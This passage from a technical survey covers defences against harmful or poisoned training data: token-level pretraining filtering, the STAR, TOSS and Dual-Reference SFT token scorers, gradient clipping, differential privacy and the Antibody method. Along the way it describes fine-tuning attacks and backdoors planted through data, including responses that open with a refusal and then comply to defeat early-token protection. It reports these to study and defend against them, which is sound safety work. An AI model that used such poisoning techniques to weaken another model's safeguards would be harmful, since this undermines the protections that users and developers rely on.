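
Comparing models is worth the cost when reading the data can't settle the question. This is the case when another model wrote the data and its origin is uncertain, especially if it may share a base with the model in training. It is also the case when the text gives a reader little to judge, as with number lists, or when an undetected trait would do serious damage. A developer can proceed as follows:

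1. Record which model generated each part of the data, what its base model was and what instructions it had.
2. Filter the examples individually, which is cheap and removes open harm.
3. Measure each source as a whole, with persona vectors for known traits and a search for a hidden instruction for unknown ones.
4. Fine-tune the intended base model on the complete dataset, using the intended training method.
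5. Put the same questions to the model before and after training, under the system prompts found in the data as well as the standard one.
6. If the answers differ in a worrying way, or the stakes are high, run an auditing agent several times.

The fourth step should not substitute a smaller model, because a trait that passes between copies of one model may not pass to a different model. It should also include the clean examples, since the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted in number lists took effect only alongside similar clean lists.

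A fine-tuning service trains the customer's model anyway, so the comparison only adds testing. A developer who wants to vet a supplier's data before the main run has to do an extra training run.

Smaller changes take more answers to detect. Detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 6.7% to 25.6%, as in the maths experiment, takes about 45 independent answers from each model for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. Under the same conditions, a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 600 from each model.

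If the comparison reveals a harmful trait, removing the worst-looking examples is unlikely to be enough, so it is safer to reject everything from that source. A developer who has already trained on the data may still be able to repair the model. Askin and colleagues found that training misaligned models on good answers, or with an aligned teacher, lowered misalignment almost to its original level, even when the new data covered a different task from the data that caused the problem.

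## Finding the harmful tokens inside an example

Token scores let a developer keep a mixed example without training on its harmful passage. This works only if the harm is in particular tokens and a classifier can find them with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

Language models can learn from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from occasional quotations in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents would have to remove all those pages to keep the French out.

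Rathi and Radford want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of a model. The models they could afford to train were too small to show such abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. A good filter would remove medical knowledge and leave biology, its close neighbour, intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages and compared three filters:

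- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels medical.
- Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the text but takes no gradient from them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the original never reaches the model.

Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the surrounding words. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

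The researchers express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is 10. Both slowdowns grew with model size, and for the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, they were over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Larger models in this experiment also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it did about as well as one with 330 million.

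The researchers varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. Among models that were equally bad at medical text, those with token filtering were better at biology than those with document filtering, so the advantage of token filtering did not come simply from filtering more.

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure because loss masking acts on it directly, so the researchers also gave the largest models questions to answer. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. In free-form answers to health questions, correctness fell by a factor of ten or more, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

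Someone with access to a model's parameters can try to train the knowledge back in. This took about nine times as much medical text after token removal as after document filtering, and about four times as much as after loss masking.

Token removal also made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions on the missing subject. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that after token filtering, a model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones to refuse the right questions. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions in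 one medical field and answer those in another.

### Labelling the tokens

Pretraining data comes without labels for individual tokens, so Rathi and Radford made their own:

1. Take a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They used one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.
2. Have a language model describe each feature, and keep those with reliable medical descriptions. About 600 remained.
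3. Label a token medical if at least two of these features respond to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the mean.
4. Extend the label to any neighbouring token that activates at least one of the features, and repeat until nothing changes. This captures the phrase "insert the catheter" as well as the word "catheter".
5. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical, and run it over all the pretraining data.

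The last step avoids running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus, which would take too much compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" has different meanings in virology and computer security.

The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping even a few of its labels at random made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing nearly all medical tokens along with many harmless ones. Large models can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, though aggressive filtering made them somewhat worse at everything.

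A developer without a suitable autoencoder can use a simpler method, which is to train a classifier on labels for whole documents, giving each token the label of its document. When the researchers tried this, the classifier still learned to pick out individual medical tokens, and the filter based on it was only slightly worse than the one that used an autoencoder.

### Limits of the medical stand-in

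Medicine is an easy subject to filter because medical text is plentiful and an existing autoencoder already had hundreds of medical features. Rathi and Radford warn that this may not be true of more realistic and difficult subjects. The models that produced their labels were also far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to label its data.

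The classifier flags tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens that teach a model medicine. It may miss some influential tokens, and much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from those few. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

The experiment also tests only the removal of a large body of knowledge. Gu and colleagues found that a model may learn almost none of a large set of facts when those facts make up a small share of its data, so a filter that misses some medical tokens can still work well. But a few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and a classifier with the same error rate might leave that many in the data. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for misaligned behaviour, but they didn't test this.

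### Three scores for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to run several large models over every token. The model being fine-tuned already has the knowledge to answer harmful requests, and the developer usually wants it to keep refusing them.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* turns an ordinary guardrail model into a token scorer called STAR. The guardrail judges the prompt with the first five tokens of the response, then with the first ten, and so on. Each time, the score is

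v = σ(ℓ_safe − ℓ_unsafe)

where the two ℓ are the guardrail's raw scores for the answers "safe" and "unsafe", and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Every token in the latest group of five gets the loss

v · CE + (1 − v) · λ · KL

CE is the ordinary training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The constant λ is usually 0.5. The model learns the tokens normally if the response looks safe so far, but if it looks unsafe, the loss mainly keeps the model's predictions close to the reference model's.

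TOSS, the method that Li and colleagues propose, needs no guardrail. It compares two reference models, both made from the original model. One is fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on useful ones. If h and u are the probabilities they give to a token in the customer's data, its score is

S = log(h / u)

A high score means the token is much more typical of the harmful model. TOSS ranks all response tokens in the dataset together and masks the loss on the top 10%. A variant, TOSS-Pro, then adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful model's training data, retrains that model and scores all the tokens again.

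Dual-Reference SFT, from An and colleagues, also uses two reference models, but one of them is simply the original, aligned model. The other is a misaligned copy, fine-tuned on 2,500 harmful answers. Let p be the aligned model's probability for a token and n the misaligned model's. The method first computes

η = 1 − 4 · min(p/(p + n), 1/2)

which is −1 when the aligned model finds the token at least as likely as the misaligned model does, and approaches 1 when it finds the token far less likely. It then multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

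σ(β(η rₙ − rₚ)) · (1 − η)

where rₚ and rₙ are the logarithms of the trained model's probability divided by p and by n. With β at 0.001, the value used in the experiments, the first factor stays close to 1/2, so the token's weight is approximately

w = min(1, 2p/(p + n))

If both models assign the token the same probability, the weight is 1. If the misaligned model assigns it ten times the probability that the other model does, the weight is 0.18, and at a hundred times it is 0.02.

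### One response scored by hand

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the response in the training data is "Sure, guess the password. Or ask them." The table uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, ignores punctuation and scores each token separately. The same misaligned model provides h for TOSS and n for Dual-Reference SFT.

| Token | STAR weight v | Aligned p | Misaligned n = h | Useful u | TOSS score | Dual-Reference weight |
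|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| guess | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| password | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Or | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.47 | 1 |
| ask | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 1 |
| them | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | 1 |

If the top 10% of the dataset begins at a score of 2, TOSS masks only "guess". It keeps "Sure" because a model trained on useful answers often starts that way too. Dual-Reference SFT almost eliminates the contribution of "Sure" to training, because the aligned model would rarely produce it in reply to this request. But it keeps most of the contribution of "the password", because even an aligned model can predict how the sentence continues after "Sure, guess".

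STAR gives low weights to the whole harmful sentence. It also gives low weights to the good advice that follows, because the guardrail scores everything written so far.

The methods also differ in their effect over repeated training steps. At the start, the KL term for "guess" is zero because the model has not changed yet, so the model learns the token at 15% of the normal strength. As the token becomes more likely, the KL term opposes further increases more strongly. For this token in isolation, the two effects balance when its probability has risen from 1% to about 13%, or to about 2.3% if the guardrail score is 0.01 instead of 0.15. Dual-Reference SFT has almost no such opposing effect at its usual setting, so a weight of 0.10 slows the learning of "guess" but doesn't limit how likely the token can become. TOSS takes no gradient from "guess", but it still trains the model to continue with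 "the password" afterwards.

*Shape it Up!* proves an upper limit on the damage from STAR-guided training. The share of harmful responses can exceed the original model's by at most

√(2ε) + δ

where ε is the average KL divergence over whole responses and δ is the guardrail's worst miss rate on a harmful group of tokens. This is a loose guarantee. If ε is only 0.02, the first term already allows an increase of 20 percentage points, and an attacker who can fool the guardrail can make δ large. The theorem also measures ε on responses that the trained model writes itself, while training restrains the model on the customer's responses.

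### Results against filters for whole examples

STAR can be compared directly with an example filter because the experiments used the same guardrail, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, for both. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 90.19% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | No defence | Example filter | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad (harmful examples only) | 3.27% | 79.23% | 89.42% |
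| PureBad with a misleading ending | 1.35% | 14.81% | 84.62% |
| Maths problems, 5% replaced by PureBad | 4.23% | 55.19% | 95.00% |

In the first row, STAR almost restores the original model's safety. But this result is little help in judging whether the token is the right unit, because PureBad responses are harmful throughout and their STAR scores stay near zero. The gain probably comes from the KL term, which protects the model even when the guardrail detects harm with only moderate confidence. The KL term also makes the method less dependent on a good guardrail. With the less accurate Llama Guard-3-8B, STAR reached 90.19% and the example filter 56.35%.

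The second row is better evidence for finer scoring. The misleading ending raises the guardrail's score only near the end of the response, so the harmful tokens before it keep their low weights. An example filter uses only the final verdict, which the ending has distorted.

*Shape it Up!* tested how often the guardrail needs to score an example, using the examples with misleading endings and λ set to 1. Scoring after every token gave 86.92% on AdvBench and 73.64% on HEx-PHI. Scoring after every 15 tokens, or a sentence or so, gave 81.54% and 65.15%. Finer scoring helped, but most of the protection remained at the longer interval.

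Li and colleagues compared TOSS with SEAL, a method that ranks whole examples and drops the worst. Their dataset had 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared responses from the model trained with each method against those from a model fine-tuned on all the data. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method's response, so 50% would be a tie.

| Model | Method | Anthropic safety test | HEx-PHI | Ordinary tasks |
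|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SEAL | 58.20% | 68.83% | 57.41% |
| Llama-3-8B | TOSS | 88.82% | 87.54% | 68.37% |
| Llama-3-8B | TOSS-Pro | 88.85% | 93.79% | 68.85% |
| Llama-2-7B | SEAL | 58.57% | 50.33% | 52.51% |
| Llama-2-7B | TOSS | 83.22% | 69.90% | 57.29% |
| Llama-2-7B | TOSS-Pro | 86.98% | 74.43% | 60.73% |

The comparison puts SEAL at a disadvantage. Every method discarded 10% of the data, but about 20% of the examples were harmful, so even a perfect ranking of examples would have left almost half of the harmful ones. TOSS could use its 10% to remove the worst tokens. It also did better than SEAL at the other discard rates tested.

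For a fairer test of the token as a unit, Li and colleagues averaged the TOSS score itself over each example and dropped whole examples. The results were substantially worse than with masking individual tokens, on both safety and ordinary tasks. Results also got worse when they masked the same share of tokens in every example instead of ranking all tokens together. Harmful examples have many more tokens to mask than benign ones, so masking an equal share removes too few tokens from harmful examples and too many from benign ones.

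A win rate does not measure how safe a model is in absolute terms. In another experiment, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's responses to HEx-PHI requests 90.8% of the time, but the attack success rate was 53%, compared with 88% after ordinary fine-tuning.

An and colleagues compared Dual-Reference SFT with other training methods, but not with an example filter. They used their examples that combine a harmful question with a harmless task. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI. The middle column is for a method that protects only the early tokens of a response.

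| Harmless task | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early-token protection | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-2-7B | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Maths | Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | Gemma-3-4B | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

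Dual-Reference SFT was the safest method in every row, but only one of the six results would be acceptable in a public product. Every example in these datasets contained a harmful pair. When only 1% of the maths examples contained one, the method cut the rate for Qwen from 31.8% to 16.3%. It also lowered the rate after fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue summaries with no open harm, from 22.1% to 2.1% for Llama and from 20.5% to 14.2% for Qwen.

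### Protecting the first few tokens

An approach that needs less compute is to skip the scoring and protect the positions where refusals usually begin. Li and colleagues found the strongest shift towards unsafe behaviour at those positions, but also some at later ones. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but less useful.

Their examples show why the model became less useful. In a reading-comprehension exercise, the response is the letter and text of the correct option, so the first five tokens contain most of the answer, and TOSS kept them.

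The early-token method in the last table is gentler than masking. Called Deep Token in *Shape it Up!* and Constrained SFT by An and colleagues, it multiplies each token's gradient by

2 / (1 + (q/p)^β)

where q is the trained model's current probability for the token and p the original model's. For tokens two to five, β is 2. After the fifth token, it is 0.1. Once an early token has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its gradient falls to 2% of normal. For a later token the figure is 89%, so the method barely restrains anything after the fifth position.

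An attacker can exploit early-token protection by starting harmful responses with a safe-sounding sentence. In *Shape it Up!*, a model fine-tuned on such responses with this protection gave safe answers to 0.96% of AdvBench requests, no better than the 3.65% without any defence. It had learned to refuse first and then comply. With STAR, the model gave safe answers to 91.92% of the requests.

Early-token protection can also interfere with ordinary learning. In the experiment with maths problems and 5% harmful examples, the protected model solved 12.36% of test problems, compared with 36.39% for STAR and 32.98% with no defence. Tuning may explain this, since An and colleagues saw only small losses in maths with the same method. *Shape it Up!* also found that the method preserved safety much better in Llama-2-7B, a model for which the method's inventors had chosen the settings.

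Another option is to protect certain words wherever they appear. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for "safety tokens" by having an aligned model respond to harmful requests. At each position, they took the aligned model's probability for every token in the vocabulary and subtracted the probability from the corresponding model without safety training. They then averaged the differences for each token. The ten tokens with the highest averages included "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

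They then changed the probabilities of the top 50 tokens while Qwen2.5-7B responded to harmful requests. Raising the probabilities cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens increased it to 41.5%. Making the same changes to 50 random tokens made little difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety relies on a small set of tokens. The blocking result suggests a weaker conclusion. Most attacks still failed with all 50 tokens blocked, so the model must have had other ways to refuse. The boosting result is also hard to interpret without a test on harmless requests, since a model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" might refuse those too.

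Their training method keeps the model's probabilities for the safety tokens close to their original values and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained. They report attack success rates of 5.75% to 9.27% on one collection of harmful requests and 13.5% to 29.5% on another when up to 10% of the training data is harmful. The method protects refusals without identifying harmful tokens in the data, but its list of safety tokens comes from one kind of refusal and may not suit every language or style.

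### Context, blind spots and cost

The meaning of a token depends on the text around it, and none of the three fine-tuning scores uses all of that text. A guardrail scores a partial response without the text that follows, so it may give full weight to an innocent opening that leads into harmful instructions. The reference models also condition only on earlier text. For pretraining, Rathi and Radford avoided this problem with a classifier that uses the text both before and after each token.

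Earlier text can also make a reference model less reliable. Wang and colleagues note that an aligned model becomes less likely to refuse when the preceding text is already a harmful answer. An and colleagues measured this effect on their own method, which suppressed the early tokens of harmful responses most strongly and later ones less, consistent with the high weight for "the password" in the worked example. Wang and colleagues try to correct for the effect by also running the aligned model on the response without the prompt.

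Some harm can't be located in individual tokens. In a long set of instructions, every token may be ordinary and only the combination dangerous. The number lists that carry subliminal traits are an even harder case, because there is no obvious reason why a reference model trained on openly harmful answers would assign a higher probability to one number than another.

A reference model also needs enough harmful training data to work well. When Li and colleagues reduced the harmful model's training data from 1,300 examples to 500, the TOSS win rate on HEx-PHI for Llama-2-7B fell from about 70% to 43.81%, worse than using no defence. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised it to 73.87%, because the method found more harmful examples in the customer's data. Dual-Reference SFT still worked well with 500 examples but was noticeably weaker with 250.

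The range of harms in the reference data matters as well as the number of examples. If the misaligned model has not been trained on some kind of harm or anything similar, it gives tokens of that kind the same probabilities as the aligned model does, and Dual-Reference SFT trains on them at full weight. When Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the reference data and then added them to the customer's data, TOSS still made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did. This is encouraging, although privacy violations may be similar enough to the other harms for training on those to carry over. When the customer's data contained no openly harmful examples, TOSS did no better than SEAL on HEx-PHI, with win rates of 55.75% and 55.57%.

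Scoring tokens takes a moderate amount of computing. STAR took 0.43 minutes to score 100 PureBad examples on eight A40 graphics processors when the guardrail ran every five tokens, and 1.92 minutes when it ran after every token. At those speeds, 100,000 similar examples would take about 7 and 32 hours, respectively. Reference models are faster because a single pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. On four newer H200 processors, An and colleagues needed 62 seconds to train the misaligned model and 52 seconds to score about 8,000 maths problems.

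TOSS requires training and running two extra models, and TOSS-Pro repeats part of that work. But a developer can reuse the selected tokens with other models that divide text in the same way. The tokens that Li and colleagues selected with Llama-3-8B also improved safety in two such models, both smaller.

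## Computing per-example gradients and limiting each example's effect

Token scores help only if some model recognises the harmful tokens. Other methods limit how far any single example can move the parameters, or weaken examples whose effect on the model looks dangerous. Many of these need each example's gradient, or at least the gradient's length, which ordinary training doesn't compute.

### Why training never has the separate gradients

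Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply a vector for each token by a matrix of parameters. Training first runs a forward pass, which computes the loss. A backward pass then works out how the loss would change if each layer's output changed. If aₜ is a layer's input at token t and eₜ is this error signal at its output, one example's gradient for the matrix is

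G = Σ aₜ eₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table of every entry of aₜ multiplied by every entry of eₜ. Training software sums these tables over all tokens of all examples in one matrix multiplication, so it stores only the total in memory.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per number. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 64 therefore takes 896 GB, more than eleven 80 GB graphics processors can hold. Processing the examples one at a time avoids this but is slower than processing them together. If LoRA is used to train only 40 million parameters, the 64 gradients take about 5 GB.

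### Finding lengths without forming gradients

Some methods need only the length, or norm, of each gradient. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to get it from numbers that training computes anyway. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended the method to sequences of tokens and called it ghost clipping, because the per-example gradient never appears. Multiplying out the sum above gives

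‖G‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(eₛ · eₜ)

where s and t both run over the example's tokens. Suppose an example has two tokens, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and error signals (2, 0) and (1, 1). Its gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the squares of the entries add up to 12. The formula gives 4 for each token paired with itself and 2 for each of the two cross terms, which is also 12.

The squared norm of the full gradient is the sum of the squared norms of the layers' gradients. This fails if a model uses the same parameters in two places, and many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict the next token. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that efficient clipping methods usually assume the norms can be added this way.

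The formula compares every token with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that forming the full gradient is more efficient for long enough texts. The table gives the computational requirements that Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) derive in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* for clipping each example's gradient in one layer. The layer has d inputs and p outputs, and the batch has B examples of T tokens each.

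| Method | Backward passes | Computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no clipping | 1 | 6BTpd | None |
| One example at a time | B | 6BTpd | None |
| Storing every gradient | 1 | 8BTpd | Bpd |
| Ghost clipping | 2 | 10BTpd + O(BT²) | 2BT² |
| Book-Keeping | 1 | About 6BTpd | The smaller of 2BT² and Bpd |

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and texts of 512 tokens, ghost clipping needs 1/32 as much extra memory as storing the per-example gradients. The two methods need the same amount at about 2,900 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens ghost clipping needs eight times as much.

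Ghost clipping runs one backward pass to find each example's gradient norm, multiplies each example's loss by the factor that would bring its gradient within the permitted length, and runs a second backward pass on the weighted losses. Bu and colleagues' Book-Keeping method keeps the error signals from the first pass and uses them to compute the weighted sum of gradients without a second backward pass. On GPT-2, it ran at 83% of the speed of ordinary training and used less than 1% more memory.

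*ZEMA* (2026) reduces the overhead in a different way. Its software forms each example's gradient in small pieces inside the graphics processor, then uses and discards them before they reach main memory. This took 181 milliseconds per update but replaced a 148-millisecond computation that training needed anyway, so it added about 33 milliseconds.

### Comparing the directions of gradients

The same double sum gives the inner product of two examples' gradients if s runs over the tokens of one example and t over those of the other. A positive value means a small gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. *Sven* (2026) computes all the inner products within a batch with one forward pass, one backward pass and some arithmetic for each layer. In *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025), computing a measure based on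 such inner products raised the time per update on GPT-2 from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

Random projection can provide the stored summary of each gradient needed to compare examples from different batches. The software multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with k rows, whose entries are 1/√k or −1/√k, and keeps the k resulting numbers. On average, the inner product of two projected gradients equals that of the originals. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is 1/√k.

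With k = 8,192, the error is about 0.011 and each summary takes 16 KB. A dataset of 100,000 examples then needs 1.6 GB, compared with 1.4 million GB for the full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model. The random matrix is itself too large to store, so software can regenerate its entries from a seed whenever it needs them. A cheaper but less accurate option is to project the inputs and error signals of each layer with two small random matrices P and Q. Since

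P G Qᵀ = Σ (P aₜ)(Q eₜ)ᵀ

the software never has to form G.

An error of 0.011 can be larger than the similarity being measured. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosine similarity was only about 0.006. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take a million numbers per example. The paper instead restricted the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most in a chosen part of the model.

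### Clipping one large gradient

Suppose a batch has 63 benign examples with gradients of length 1 and one harmful example with a gradient of length 10, all pointing in unrelated directions. The sum of the benign gradients has length √63, or 7.9. Adding the harmful gradient increases the length to √(63 + 100), or 12.8. The cosine similarity between the batch's mean gradient and the harmful gradient is therefore 10/12.8, or 0.78, so one example in 64 largely determines the direction of the update.

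Per-example clipping sets a maximum length C and shortens any longer gradient to that length. With C = 1, all 64 gradients have length 1, their sum has length 8, and the similarity falls to 1/8.

Many training runs already use a different kind of gradient clipping, which shortens the averaged gradient. This makes the step smaller but doesn't change its direction, so the similarity would stay at 0.78.

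Per-example clipping doesn't change a harmful gradient that already has length 1. It also can't stop the gradients of harmful examples from adding up. If ten of the 64 examples are harmful and their clipped gradients all point the same way, the similarity is 10/√(100 + 54), or 0.81, slightly higher than for the single unclipped gradient.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a guarantee that the result of a computation reveals little about any one record in its data. Training can provide it by adding noise to clipped gradients:

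1. Clip each example's gradient to length C.
2. Add up the clipped gradients.
3. Add random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's entry in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

One more example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. The guarantee covers the whole training run. If X′ is a dataset, X is the same dataset with one example more or less, and M is the training procedure, then for every set Y of possible models

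P(M(X) ∈ Y) ≤ e^κ · P(M(X′) ∈ Y) + δ

Here κ, usually written ε, and δ are small numbers that measure how much privacy is lost in training. The probabilities come from the randomness in training.

Y can be any set of models, including those that comply with a particular harmful request. The guarantee then limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance that training produces such a model. For k poisoned examples, applying the inequality k times replaces e^κ with e^(kκ), and the δ term grows too. The table shows the upper limits on this chance, ignoring δ, if it is 0.1% without the poisoned examples.

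| Poisoned examples | κ = 3 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.12% |
| 10 | No limit | 0.27% |
| 50 | No limit | 15% |
| 90 | No limit | No limit |

Li, Tramèr and colleagues used κ = 3 and κ = 8 in their experiments. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch language, so a guarantee at κ = 3 would not cover that attack. The attack could still fail, because the inequality describes the worst case and clipping with noise may work much better in practice.

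The limit weakens because harmful gradients that point in the same direction add up. In a single update with C = 1 and σ = 1, one harmful gradient moves the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise in its direction, but ten that point in the same direction can move it by ten standard deviations.

A smaller κ requires more noise, which makes the customer's task harder to learn. At κ = 3, the loss in performance can be modest. Bu and colleagues cite a private GPT-2 that scored 64.6 on BLEU, a measure of text quality, when writing restaurant descriptions, compared with 66.8 for a non-private one. Li, Tramèr and colleagues got their best results with a limit C so low that it shortened almost every gradient throughout training. Such a limit keeps a rare but useful example from having more influence than a routine one.

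### Weighting examples by the chance of a refusal

Clipping treats benign and harmful examples alike. Antibody, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, tries to tell them apart by using the model's tendency to refuse. For each training prompt x with response y, it compares the probability of y with that of a generic refusal y_r, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

rᵢ = log(π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(y_r | xᵢ))

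wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

Here π is the current model's probability, and the sum runs over the batch. Multiplying each example's loss by wᵢ gives the weighted update, so Antibody doesn't need per-example gradients.

If every benign example in the batch of 64 has r = 2 and the harmful one has r = −2, the harmful example gets 1/55 of the weight of a benign one. Even if its gradient has length 10, its similarity to the update is 0.02, compared with 0.125 after clipping.

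The software recomputes the weights at every update, so if the model starts to learn the harmful answers, their probability rises and so does their weight. Antibody therefore prepares the model before the customer's data arrives. One added training term reduces how much a small step can lower the loss on known harmful answers, so that harmful gradients start out small. Another simulates such a step and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards.

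The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn. The model is Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest are maths problems.

| Training | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| With smaller harmful gradients | 13.02% | 16.00% |
| With weights during fine-tuning as well | 4.44% | 13.83% |
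| With refusals after a simulated harmful step as well | 1.24% | 15.07% |

The full method kept the harmful score between 0.95% and 1.29% as the harmful fraction rose from 5% to 25%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose from 10.68% to 27.85%.

The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so if every example is harmful, they share the full weight and the method only changes which of them count most. The weights would therefore do little to protect the model against an upload of only harmful examples, though the preparation might still help.

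Response length could also be a problem. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so at an average of 0.8 per token, the log probability is −2.2 for ten tokens and −45 for 200. Applied as written, the formula would give a long benign answer almost no weight in a batch with short ones. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that responses in a batch have similar lengths.

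Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, where its harmful score was 24.18%. Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between the customer's data and trusted refusals, scored 11.44%. Length may have contributed, but this test also used 100 passes through the data instead of 20. A high learning rate also weakened the defence, and the harmful score started to rise substantially at ten times the usual rate. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and the one-off preparation took 5.81 hours instead of 1.00.

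### Selecting examples with ordinary gradient norms

Bach and colleagues use gradient length as a warning sign. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 benign instructions and responses, using a fifth of the examples each time. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench for each way of choosing that fifth.

| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
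| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Nearest the median gradient norm | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradient norms | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Their method applies this to each batch during training. It discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, computes the gradient norms of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median norm. In a longer test, they trained on four benign datasets in turn and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. For the Qwen model, the rate was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with a random 20% and 10.2% with their method. For Llama, the rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%.

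Choosing the examples with the smallest norms was safer still, at 8.4% and 13.3%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Llama. The advantage of choosing examples near the median is therefore that the model learns more from them, not that they are safer.

The examples with large gradients were mostly short answers, such as category labels. They averaged 11.5 tokens and had a mean gradient norm of 16.77, while those with the smallest gradients averaged 201.7 tokens and had a mean norm of 1.35. Averaging the loss over more tokens cancels more of the differences between token gradients. If token gradients pointed in unrelated directions and grew in proportion to the loss, the differences in length and average loss would predict a ratio of about 13 between the two groups' mean norms. The actual ratio is 12.4, so a large norm may indicate little more than a short answer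 to which the model assigns low probability.

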